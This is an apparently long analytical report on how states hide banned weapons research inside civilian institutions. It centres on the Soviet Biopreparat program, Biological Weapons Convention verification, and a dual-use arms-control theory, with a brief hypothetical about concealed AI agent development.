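# Civilian Institutions as Cover for Prohibited Research Programs

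## How a civilian institution can hide prohibited research

Several states have run banned weapons programs inside drug institutes, factories, universities and companies that also did, or claimed to do, lawful work. A weapons program needs trained scientists, specialised buildings and a steady flow of purchases, and outsiders can detect much of this from satellite pictures, trade records and scientists' careers. A civilian institution provides an innocent explanation for activity that a state could not easily hide.

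Inspectors have encountered this problem mostly in biology, chemistry and nuclear physics. It would also arise in AI if governments allowed tools such as coding assistants but banned autonomous general agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals across many fields with little human direction. A company might then sell the permitted product and use the same staff and computers to work on the banned one.

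Cover is a lawful activity, real or invented, that explains the people, buildings and purchases of a prohibited program. At a vaccine institute, the vaccine work explains the microbiologists and sealed laboratories, even if prohibited research also takes place there. A front company is a firm that looks independent but belongs to, or takes orders from, the body running the hidden program. A defence ministry might set up a trading firm with its own name and bank account to buy laboratory equipment that the ministry would rather not order itself. Dual-use describes anything that can serve both permitted and prohibited purposes. A fermenter, a steel tank for growing microorganisms, is dual-use because it can produce either vaccines or biological agents.

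"Dual-use" describes equipment or knowledge, not anyone's intentions, whereas cover requires someone to deceive. Most owners of fermenters, for example, make enzymes, food cultures or drugs. An inspector who treats dual-use equipment as evidence of cover will wrongly accuse many factories.

### Three arrangements

In the simplest case, a real civilian institution has a hidden part that does prohibited research. Biopreparat, which carried out weapons research inside the Soviet pharmaceutical industry, worked largely this way. Such an institution makes real products, and many of its employees may know of no other work. This makes inspection harder because most of what the managers say will be true. The inspector has to look for staff, rooms or spending that the lawful work does not explain.

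In other cases, the weapons site comes first and the civilian purpose follows. Iraq declared Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant, as a factory for animal feed and biopesticides. This kind of cover can fail if the site doesn't make sense as a business. An inspector who knows the industry can ask who its customers are, whether its costs are reasonable and whether its output is in proportion to its equipment.

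South Africa's Project Coast used a third arrangement, in which the state founds a laboratory and disguises it as a private firm. The scientists may do a good deal of ordinary contract work. The state hides its ownership and funding of the firm, so an inspector can learn more from company registers, contracts and bank transfers than from the laboratory itself. Such a firm can also mislead domestic auditors, suppliers and members of parliament, who may not know of the program.

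A single program can combine these arrangements. A site can also shift from one to another, for example when a factory starts making the product its managers had only pretended to make.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

An inspector also needs a rule that separates lawful from unlawful work. In biology that rule is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Kiribati became its 189th member in May 2025, according to CBW Events, Richard Guthrie's reporting service on the treaty's meetings.

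Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bars members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

The article defines what is forbidden by purpose and quantity rather than by listing organisms or machines. This lets the treaty cover agents that nobody had discovered in 1972, but it also means that identical equipment can be lawful in one building and unlawful in the next. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but another with the same strain and the same fermenter breaks the law if it grows the bacteria in bulk and has no peaceful use for them. Inspectors can measure quantity,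 but purpose is harder to establish because they have to infer it from records, interviews and whether the declared work makes sense.

Research is even harder to classify as lawful or unlawful. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention names development and production but does not mention research, and member states may lawfully run programs to defend themselves against biological attack. Those programs study the same pathogens an attacker would, often in secret, so early laboratory work can look the same in a lawful program and an unlawful one, even to a specialist in the room.

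### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody standing authority to inspect a suspected laboratory. Nuclear and chemical treaties rely on international agencies with their own inspectors, but this convention has only a small support unit that organises meetings and helps members with paperwork. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five permanent members hold vetoes. The UN Secretary-General can send investigators after an alleged use of biological weapons, but this helps little with a program still in the laboratory.

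Members instead exchange declarations each year, known as confidence-building measures. They agreed to this in 1986 and widened the exchange in 1991. The forms ask about high-containment laboratories, defence programs, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons programs. No one checks the answers, and a government that submits nothing faces no penalty. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half the members filed in a given year. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still described complete reporting as an "ultimate objective" and suggested that struggling governments file in stages. It also proposed further voluntary transparency measures but acknowledged that these are "not a substitute for verification". Even a false declaration has some value to an investigator, because it commits a government to an account that later evidence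 can contradict.

BWC members have tried once to add inspections. In 1994 they set up an Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument, and its mandate included "possible verification measures" (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2023). By the spring of 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had put forward a full draft with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected ones.

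The United States rejected the protocol that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Other delegations also had objections to the text, notably over export controls. Most were ready to go on negotiating, but they did not do so without the United States. In December 2001 the American delegation proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference then under way suspended its work for a year. Verification dropped off the formal agenda. According to CBW Events, Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the present talks, has pointed out that, as a further consequence, members have not studied the technical side of verification since an expert report in 1993.

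The subject came up again in 2022, when the treaty's Ninth Review Conference created a working group to recommend measures in seven areas, including compliance and verification. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, described this as the first formal discussion of verification under the treaty in 20 years. The group works by consensus, so a single delegation can block it. Members had hoped for a report by the end of 2025, but that December's session ended without one, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

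By the end of the next August's session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The agreement is less firm than this figure suggests, because delegations accept each paragraph provisionally and can withdraw if the whole report fails. On the session's first day, some declined to confirm wording they had already accepted in private. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. A separate question, how far a state may refuse to export biological materials and technology that another state wants for peaceful work, is deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

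Even if members agree on the report, it would not create an inspectorate. The draft proposes another open-ended working group on verification. CBW Events reported that many delegations in 2025 wanted this group to meet for 20 days a year. Members have argued over what it may discuss and whether its output could be legally binding, though by the last day in August they had settled most of the list of topics. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the tenth session for 7–11 December 2026, the last five working days before the mandate expires. The report is due at a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to a United Nations transcript.

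### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

Mahley argued against the protocol because inspections would reveal too little about weapons and too much about everything else. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe built a general theory of arms control on much the same two problems, which they call detection and disclosure, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains very little, and they instead examine how technologies differ along two dimensions.

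Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on physical properties (a battleship carries guns and armour that a freighter lacks), whether military and civilian versions are produced the same way, where and how they are deployed, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, outsiders need more information before they can trust a promise, and satellites may not be enough.

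Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. The more uses a technology has, and the cheaper it is to add another, the more an inspector will learn that has nothing to do with the treaty. Inspectors looking for armed drones at a drone factory could also discover weaknesses in unarmed military drones, or the design of a valuable commercial power system. Governments refuse access for this reason.

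High or low values on the two dimensions give four combinations:

| Easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Effect on arms control | Episodes in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Few obstacles: violations are visible and monitoring gives little else away | 2, including long-range rockets since 1970 |
| No | No | Inspections have to be intrusive, but states can tolerate them | 6, including nuclear technology |
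| Yes | Yes | Inspections are risky, but states can often do without them or restrict them | 16, including warships |
| No | Yes | The "dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot accept them | 5, including biotechnology since 1953 |

Long-range rockets are the theory's most persuasive case, because missiles and space rockets became distinguishable while the two superpowers stayed the same. In 1964 the United States wanted to freeze missile numbers. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities to launch satellites and test missiles, so Washington asked to inspect both space and missile sites, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres, so American analysts could tell them apart. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

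Negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, so each side wanted to inspect the other's craft closely. But by then satellites served armies, shipping firms and surveyors, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures from inspection could pose an unacceptable risk. By contrast, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped battleships without any inspections, because foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction.

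Vaynman and Volpe examined every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and counted 24. Five appear twice because their ratings changed over time, making 29 episodes. They rated each episode for distinguishability and for military and civilian integration, then examined what happened when states negotiated or failed to. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

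The main result is that four of the five episodes in the dead zone produced no arms control agreement: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, and space technology since 1970. The fifth, biotechnology, led to the Biological Weapons Convention, a ban with no means of verification.

There are only five episodes, and the people who proposed the theory also did the rating. Motor vehicles provide little evidence because the data record no attempt to negotiate about them. The paper presents technology as only one of several influences on whether talks fail.

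Chemistry is harder to explain. Vaynman and Volpe give modern chemical and biological technology the same ratings: military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and the technology is little integrated in armed forces but widely integrated in civilian industry. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry with nuclear technology, among the cases where inspection is hard but possible. They explain the difference by saying that chemical weapons had only a niche role in armies, but they say the same of biological weapons. Efforts at inspection did turn out differently in the two fields. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has an intrusive inspection system, which chemical companies helped shape by pressing for limits to protect their trade secrets. If the ratings are right, heavy civilian use does not by itself rule out inspection, and the failure in biology is partly due to politics,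 timing or the nature of microbes. That also leaves some room to doubt Vaynman and Volpe's expectation that AI will land in the dead zone.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Nuclear inspections therefore have to be intrusive. Governments can accept them because reactors and enrichment plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who walks through one learns little about a country's aircraft or tanks. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. No comparable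 bargain exists for biology, and foreign inspectors have mostly reached suspected biological weapons sites after a lost war or through a separate agreement between governments.

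## Biopreparat: weapons research inside the Soviet pharmaceutical industry

Biopreparat was a Soviet agency that managed research institutes, design offices and drug factories from 1974. It officially belonged to the country's civilian microbiological industry, and it did make vaccines and antibiotics. It also did much of the research for the largest known state biological weapons program. American and British experts visited some of its buildings in 1991, after one of its institute directors defected. The Biological Weapons Convention gave their governments no right of entry, so they had to negotiate each round of visits.

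### Factories with a wartime purpose

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928. In the late 1950s the government started building weapons capacity into civilian industry. Construction of the Berdsk Chemical Factory, south of Novosibirsk, began in 1957, and a decree of August 1958 ordered a similar plant at Omutninsk, north-east of Kirov. Both would make ordinary microbiological products in peacetime and switch to biological agents in an emergency. The Ministry of Defence set up a technical bureau the same month to develop equipment for such plants and keep their military sections ready.

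Planners called a plant's ability to switch from civilian products to weapons "mobilisation capacity". An inspector who visits in peacetime sees only genuine products, so the evidence is in what else the plant could make.

None of this broke a treaty at the time, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession, and Moscow had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Biopreparat inherited the arrangement in June 1974, when it took over Berdsk and Omutninsk along with most of the bureau's key staff.

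### Why the program grew as the ban took effect

The Soviet leadership decided to expand the program shortly before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, while *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) puts the decision between 1969 and 1971. The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972 and created Biopreparat two years later. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote a long history of the program together in 2012, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from their interviews.

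Zilinskas traces the decision to a scientist and a general with different aims. Yury Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist, was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and he wanted money for genetic engineering. In a remark that may be apocryphal, he said the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing program, was interested in the weapons themselves, but he faced colleagues who thought the program had achieved little and was unnecessary given the country's growing nuclear arsenal.

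President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were being converted into a cancer research centre. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers kept telling Soviet scientists that the American program continued. According to Zilinskas, the usual story was that the United States had moved the work into universities and private industry, which is what Soviet officials were themselves doing with their own program.

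An American deception may have made it easier to believe that the United States was still running a secret program. The FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of one, some of them after November 1969. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as suggesting that this may have led to a "massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to break the treaty. He had interviewed Soviet officials and senior scientists, and had found no reference to the false reports in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Those papers start about fifteen years after the decision, so the lack of any mention in them proves little. Both claims could be true, since a government may decide to cheat for its own reasons and still build more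 anthrax capacity because it thinks an enemy is doing so.

Once the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union could not admit to having biological weapons as it could nuclear missiles, so the program had to be secret. A civilian agency provided cover, and it could also more easily recruit the molecular biologists the new program needed, who worked in universities and the Academy of Sciences rather than in military institutes.

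In 1971, Brezhnev's government issued a top-secret decree on military biotechnology that ordered the creation of Biopreparat. In 1974 it issued a civilian decree on biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. This decree was genuine, and scientists across the country did unclassified work under it. It also provided an innocent explanation for new laboratories and a sudden demand for microbiologists.

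### Who directed it, and how large it was

The government department for the microbiological industry ordered the creation of Biopreparat on 24 April 1974. *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the foreign visits, dates Biopreparat to 1973 and places it within the Ministry of Health. By 1991 its institutes supposedly belonged to the Ministry of Medical Industry. Its civilian parent mattered less than these changes suggest, because Biopreparat reported to the Fifteenth Directorate of the General Staff, the military department for biological weapons. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised all Soviet arms procurement, was also involved, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the program could not have lasted without the commission.

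Generals who were officially in the reserves held the top civilian post at Biopreparat. Major General Vsevolod Ogarkov ran the organization from 1974 to 1979, and Lieutenant General Yury Kalinin ran it from 1980 to 2001.

The state paid for the work under joint decrees issued by the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers in 1973, 1981 and 1985. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute, quoted by Zilinskas, listed these decrees and described the purpose as "biosecurity". Most of the program's papers remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money came from the defence budget and how much from civilian ministries.

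These were Biopreparat's main sites:

| Site | Official field | Part in the weapons program | American and British visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obolensk, near Moscow | Applied microbiology | Research on bacteria | January 1991, January 1994 |
| Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk (later called Vector) | Molecular biology | Research on viruses | January 1991 |
| Leningrad | Ultrapure biological preparations | Research on peptides and formulation | January 1991, and an inquiry in November 1992 |
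| Lyubuchany, near Chekhov | Immunology | Research on the immune system | January 1991 |
| Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan | Scientific and production base | Development and standby production | None in this series |
| Berdsk and Omutninsk | Chemical factories | Standby production | October 1993 and January 1994 |

Biopreparat was only one part of the program. The Ministry of Defence had its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and the ministries of agriculture and health ran others. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across the program, including at least seven or eight with mobilisation capacity, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1988 Biopreparat alone had some 40 facilities in 15 cities, though many of these were drug factories and not all took part in weapons work. Their inclusion may explain why published totals for Biopreparat and for the whole Soviet program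 are so similar.

Common estimates of Biopreparat's staff run from 30,000 to 40,000. Because the personnel records are closed, these figures must rest largely on former employees' memories, and the figures do not always cover the same groups. CounterVortex's blog article *Biopreparat* gives 30,000 for Biopreparat and another 10,000 for the Defence Ministry, a total of 40,000, and mentions totals as high as 100,000. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, gives 65,000 for the whole effort, including support staff.

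A rough check suggests that the usual range for Biopreparat's workforce is about right. Koltsovo, one of the main institutes, employed 4,200 people. If Biopreparat's 40 facilities averaged 750 to 1,000 employees each, the total would be 30,000 to 40,000. But that total includes everyone on the payroll, from weapons scientists to people who packed antibiotics.

### What employees and outsiders heard

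Soviet officials used the word "legend" for a prepared cover story about what an institution does. Biopreparat's institutes had two. The open legend, for local people and ordinary visitors, was that the institute did civilian research. The closed legend was for employees who could see that an institute with plague laboratories was doing more than drug development. They were told that it worked on defence against biological attack, which was secret but lawful. Only people with a special clearance, called F, officially knew that the work was offensive. At Koltsovo, about 30 of the 4,200 employees held it.

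The closed legend, that the work was secret but defensive, was the cleverer part of the scheme. An employee who had seen through the open legend could feel trusted with a secret and stop asking questions. If someone revealed the closed legend to a foreigner, the government could still claim to be complying with the treaty. An inspector who hears a reluctant admission of secret defensive work may therefore be hearing a second cover story.

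It is hard to know how many employees believed either story. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only a complete innocent could have failed to understand what the work was for. Other former scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda* reported that the treaty was in force but did not print the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Those who claim ignorance have an obvious reason to do so, but the clearance system was designed to let them avoid knowing.

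Each institute had two KGB departments that controlled documents and communications, and institutes used post-office box numbers as addresses. KGB officers gave briefings on the American threat but, according to the scientists, never produced evidence for it.

Biopreparat's real products strengthened its cover. It grew under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, and by 1988 it controlled Soviet production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. Its deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, dealt with Western drug companies, but he was also a colonel who had run one of the largest weapons plants. He took the name Ken Alibek after moving to the United States.

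Respectable science also helped conceal the program. On 6 October 1989, a US National Academy of Sciences delegation led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg came to Moscow to discuss biological weapons control with Soviet colleagues. According to the minutes, *Meeting of Working Groups of the US National Academy of Sciences*, they met at the Shemyakin Institute, Ovchinnikov's old institute and a leading centre of Soviet biochemistry. Its later director named it among the main institutions carrying out the secret decrees, but the Americans could not have learned this from the building or the institute's published research.

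### How much of the work was civilian

The most specific estimate is that about 15 per cent of the research institutes' work was genuinely civilian, and that they did it to support the program's cover story. It comes from later research on the program, not from Biopreparat's own records, so it is best read as an informed guess.

Biopreparat supplied a country as large as the Soviet Union with antibiotics and vaccines, so it must have spent much of its labour and floor space on making them. The state built the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk with war in mind, but their output in an ordinary year may have been almost entirely civilian. Biopreparat's drug business also expanded in the later 1980s, so the civilian share of its work was probably higher in 1988 than in 1978. Weapons work seems to have dominated the main institutes but taken up a much smaller share of the factories' capacity. Nobody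 has published a reliable figure for the institutes and factories combined.

Counting staff clearances would greatly understate how many people worked on the weapons program. At Koltsovo, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had F clearance, which meant they officially knew the purpose of the work, but many others must have contributed to it under the closed legend.

### What the West suspected

Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons program since 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents. The spores had escaped from a military plant, not one of Biopreparat's. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and in the late 1980s they presented this explanation to diplomats in Geneva and audiences in the United States. When members of the Biological Weapons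 Convention began exchanging annual declarations during the same period, the Soviet Union declared only a defensive program.

By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had what Kelly calls an impressive catalogue of intelligence, but it had not persuaded their leaders to confront Moscow at the highest level. Satellite pictures could show large microbiological plants, but the Soviet Union openly had such plants, and learning what went on inside them required a human source.

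Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. (Zilinskas gives March, but other accounts agree on October.) He could describe individual laboratories and explain how the institutes were connected, and British officials questioned him for months.

Officials in Moscow realised what he could reveal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. In December 1989 officials decided to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes, although a draft memorandum hinted at a link with the military compound. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the West and saying that an investigation was under way. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every earlier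 Soviet denial. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal the next day, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member for military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the program. Hoffman considers the letter very selective, and evidence that officials were deceiving their own president as well as foreigners. Gorbachev nevertheless knew that a program existed. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev or the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to close it. Both men denied that it existed. In August 1990 Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons," reading from notes that officials had drafted in Zaikov's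 office.

From November 1986, before Pasechnik left, the Politburo considered destroying the weapons stocks and keeping the rest of the program. Negotiators were then working on a chemical weapons treaty that might bring foreign inspectors. According to Leitenberg, the destruction apparently began only in late 1989. The prospect of inspection made Soviet leaders willing to give up the most incriminating objects but not the research, which was much easier to explain away.

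### The visit of January 1991

Gorbachev agreed in 1990 to let a joint American and British team visit Biopreparat sites. Officials then negotiated for months over how long the visits would last, which rooms counted as part of a site, what the visitors could record and which vaccinations they needed. The delay gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare their cover stories. By the time the visitors arrived, some laboratories no longer had their equipment, and production tanks were spotless.

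In January 1991, a team limited to 15 people, including interpreters, visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well.

At Obolensk, officials refused entry to the plague laboratories and to chambers for testing airborne particles, citing quarantine, which Kelly considered a pretext. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber built to withstand explosions. Because a plague laboratory does need safety rules, visitors cannot simply ignore such a refusal and can only ask whether the rule was in place before they arrived.

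At Koltsovo, technical staff told the visitors that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. International rules allowed only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, to hold the virus. Officials could not properly explain why Koltsovo had it, or why researchers were studying related viruses in a chamber suited to explosive tests.

At Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad, officials said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines ground salt. They also gave a misleading account of the institute's work on plague. Most visitors would have found these explanations hard to disprove on the spot, but this team had talked to Pasechnik, the institute's former director.

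The team had no useful access to documents, the hosts disputed its right to take samples, and nobody found a weapon. The visits still strengthened Western suspicion because the buildings matched Pasechnik's description much better than the official one. When a host may have removed the most damaging objects, comparing the site with both the official account and an independent one is often the best an inspector can do.

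The Soviet Union had asked for visits in return. In December 1991 its experts toured three current or former American military sites and the Salk Institute in Pennsylvania, a contractor that supplied vaccines to the armed forces. They saw derelict bunkers and filling lines from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

Alibek was on the Soviet side for both sets of visits. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the Western team before and during its tour. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes Biopreparat as a "state pharmaceutical agency" whose main function was to develop and make weapons. As its first deputy chief, Alibek had seen far more of the network than Pasechnik had.

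### The trilateral agreement

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Early the next year, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviets had run an offensive program, and in April he ordered an end to it. More defectors reported that work was continuing. Britain and the United States protested again in August 1992, and in September they and Russia issued a joint statement known as the Trilateral Agreement.

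Russia confirmed that it had stopped offensive research and dismantled production lines. It agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors protected commercial secrets. All three countries would host visits, in batches of four, with access to military sites to follow. Six working groups were to cover topics such as past programs, scientific exchanges and converting laboratories to peaceful use. Almost none of these plans were carried out except the visits to non-military sites, because the argument over military sites soon took up everyone's attention.

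The process began with an inquiry Yeltsin had ordered into the Leningrad institute. In November 1992 the Russians invited American and British observers to watch, but the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators looked on. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work. The observers left frustrated, both by that work and by how little the investigators had tried to find out.

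In October 1993 and January 1994, Western teams visited Berdsk, Omutninsk, a veterinary institute at Pokrov that belonged to the agricultural side of the program, and, for a second time, Obolensk. They could give as little as 24 hours' notice, but Russia could limit what they saw by defining what counted as a site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that interested the visitors, and the hosts ruled that each legal entity was a separate site. They would open the neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up another site from their quota of four. Because one address can contain several legal entities, inspectors need to settle a site's boundaries before they arrive.

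The teams found signs of weapons work since 1975 at Berdsk, Omutninsk and Pokrov. Kelly lists large production areas in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines and containment stricter than the current work required. A legitimate factory might have one of these features, but together they were hard to reconcile with ordinary drug production, since a company has no commercial reason to build a vaccine plant that can survive bombing. Still, the teams never found what Kelly calls a "smoking gun".

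### Why the return visits mattered

Russia then made its reciprocal visits, mostly to private companies. In February 1994 its experts went to two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer and a government animal-disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York. In March they visited Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool.

The US government had equipped Pfizer's site at Vigo, Indiana, to produce anthrax and fill weapons at the end of the Second World War. The remains were still there, and the Russians could see that they dated from the 1940s. Pfizer's other site, at Groton, Connecticut, was a working commercial facility. The company feared for its secrets at both sites and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally.

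Kelly thought the visits unlikely to harm Pfizer's commercial interests. Pfizer and the rest of the American drug industry worried instead that any firm could be visited by foreign officials because its own government wanted to inspect someone else. The visit to Evans Medical went much better. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had actually packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Officials from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped the company prepare, and it gave the Russians enough access to show that it had never done prohibited work. A drug company could therefore admit inspectors and still protect its secrets, at least when its government provided expert help.

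The return visits weakened the process by letting Russia answer questions about its own past with accusations against others, even though the Western governments had meant to investigate a specific breach, not set up routine mutual inspections. They also made further rounds a burden for those governments at home. Russia had many more sites of concern than the other two countries, so every additional visit there would have required another American or British company to accept one for balance.

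Talks in London and Moscow in 1994 turned to "Rules of the Road" for future visits. Russia wanted a two-day limit, narrow site boundaries and objectives that both sides had agreed in advance. It also asked for access to American medical research laboratories overseas. The United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their old weapons programs. Russia at first gave none, then made a presentation that the other two countries found badly inadequate. The last communication was a letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, in April 1996, which the Americans never answered.

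Leitenberg blames the failure of the talks on the Russian negotiators and on Yeltsin's loss of interest, and does not mention the drug companies. Kelly cites a lack of collective resolve and gives more weight to the visits to Pfizer. On the evidence, Russia's refusal to open its military institutes was the main obstacle. The return visits made it easier for Russia to stall and gave the United States less reason to press the issue. According to Kelly, the industry's anger over the visits also contributed to the American rejection of the treaty's draft inspection protocol in 2001, after the talks had ended.

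Access to Biopreparat's own institutes improved when American and European programs paid to convert them to civilian work, because foreign partners who came to manage the grants could see what the laboratories were doing. By 2014 Leitenberg considered this good assurance that the Biopreparat and agricultural sites were doing legitimate work. Kelly had been more doubtful in 2002, because many of the old directors were still in charge and the exchanges had rarely yielded information about the past. The twelve years between the two judgements may explain some of the difference. Neither man thought the grants had revealed anything about the military institutes.

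### How good the evidence is

Much of the story first came from two defectors, Pasechnik and Alibek, who had reasons to make their knowledge sound important. Pasechnik's account has held up well. The visits confirmed what he had said about the sites the teams saw, including his own institute. Alibek knew more about the network but was less reliable about matters outside it. He later described plans to put biological agents on intercontinental missiles, but he had not mentioned them in his debriefings, and Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead.

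Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers and declassified British and American documents, according to CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg worked. These sources are much broader than a memoir's. But many of the interviewees came from Biopreparat, and Zilinskas acknowledges that even its managers were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. This leaves large gaps in what historians know, including how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. In an earlier article, Zilinskas described the military part of the program as larger and more important than the civilian part, and as unknown to outsiders.

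Kelly was an eyewitness, but he was also a British official who had helped make the case against Moscow. The teams' reports remain classified, so readers cannot check his summary against them. Katayev's papers are valuable because their authors never expected foreigners to read them. They show that senior officials knew about the cover-up and argued over how to maintain it, but they are unreliable on technical details because those officials were misleading one another.

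These sources agree, and Yeltsin's government admitted, that Biopreparat did offensive weapons research under civilian cover, in breach of the treaty. The number of staff, the civilian share of the work and the program's end date are much less certain. Russia admitted in 1992 that work had continued until March of that year, but the British and Americans believed it was still going on in September.

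### Russia's position since then

After Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russian officials abandoned Yeltsin's admission and returned to the claim that the Soviet Union had only ever done defensive research. In 2002 the US government declined to certify that Russia was complying with the convention, as Jenni Rissanen reported in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (2002). The three main military institutes have stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

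Russia now alleges that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine did illegal military work. In June 2026 Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, said that newly declassified American documents supported the charge. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported that he pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax, Ebola and other diseases. Public health laboratories also study these diseases, as the Biological Weapons Convention allows, so a list of pathogens is weak evidence of a weapons program in Ukraine, as it would have been at Biopreparat.

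In April 2021 the U.S. State Department said outright for the first time that Russia had an offensive program and was violating the convention, according to the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs* article *Biological Weapons Convention*. The United States did not raise the matter formally under the treaty. The U.S. State Department's (2025) April 2025 compliance report again has an entry on Russia, alongside China, Iran and North Korea.

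Public evidence for a current program is thin. In 2012 Putin wrote that future weapons would use new principles, including "genetic" ones, and the defence minister promised to carry out the plan. The investigative outlet Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка* describes large renovations at Soviet-era chemical and biological institutes after 2016. New laboratories could serve either defence or attack. Zilinskas feared that the military institutes still held the old strains and instructions, but conceded that outsiders could not know what their scientists were doing with them.

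## Al Hakam: an Iraqi weapons plant declared as a feed and biopesticide factory

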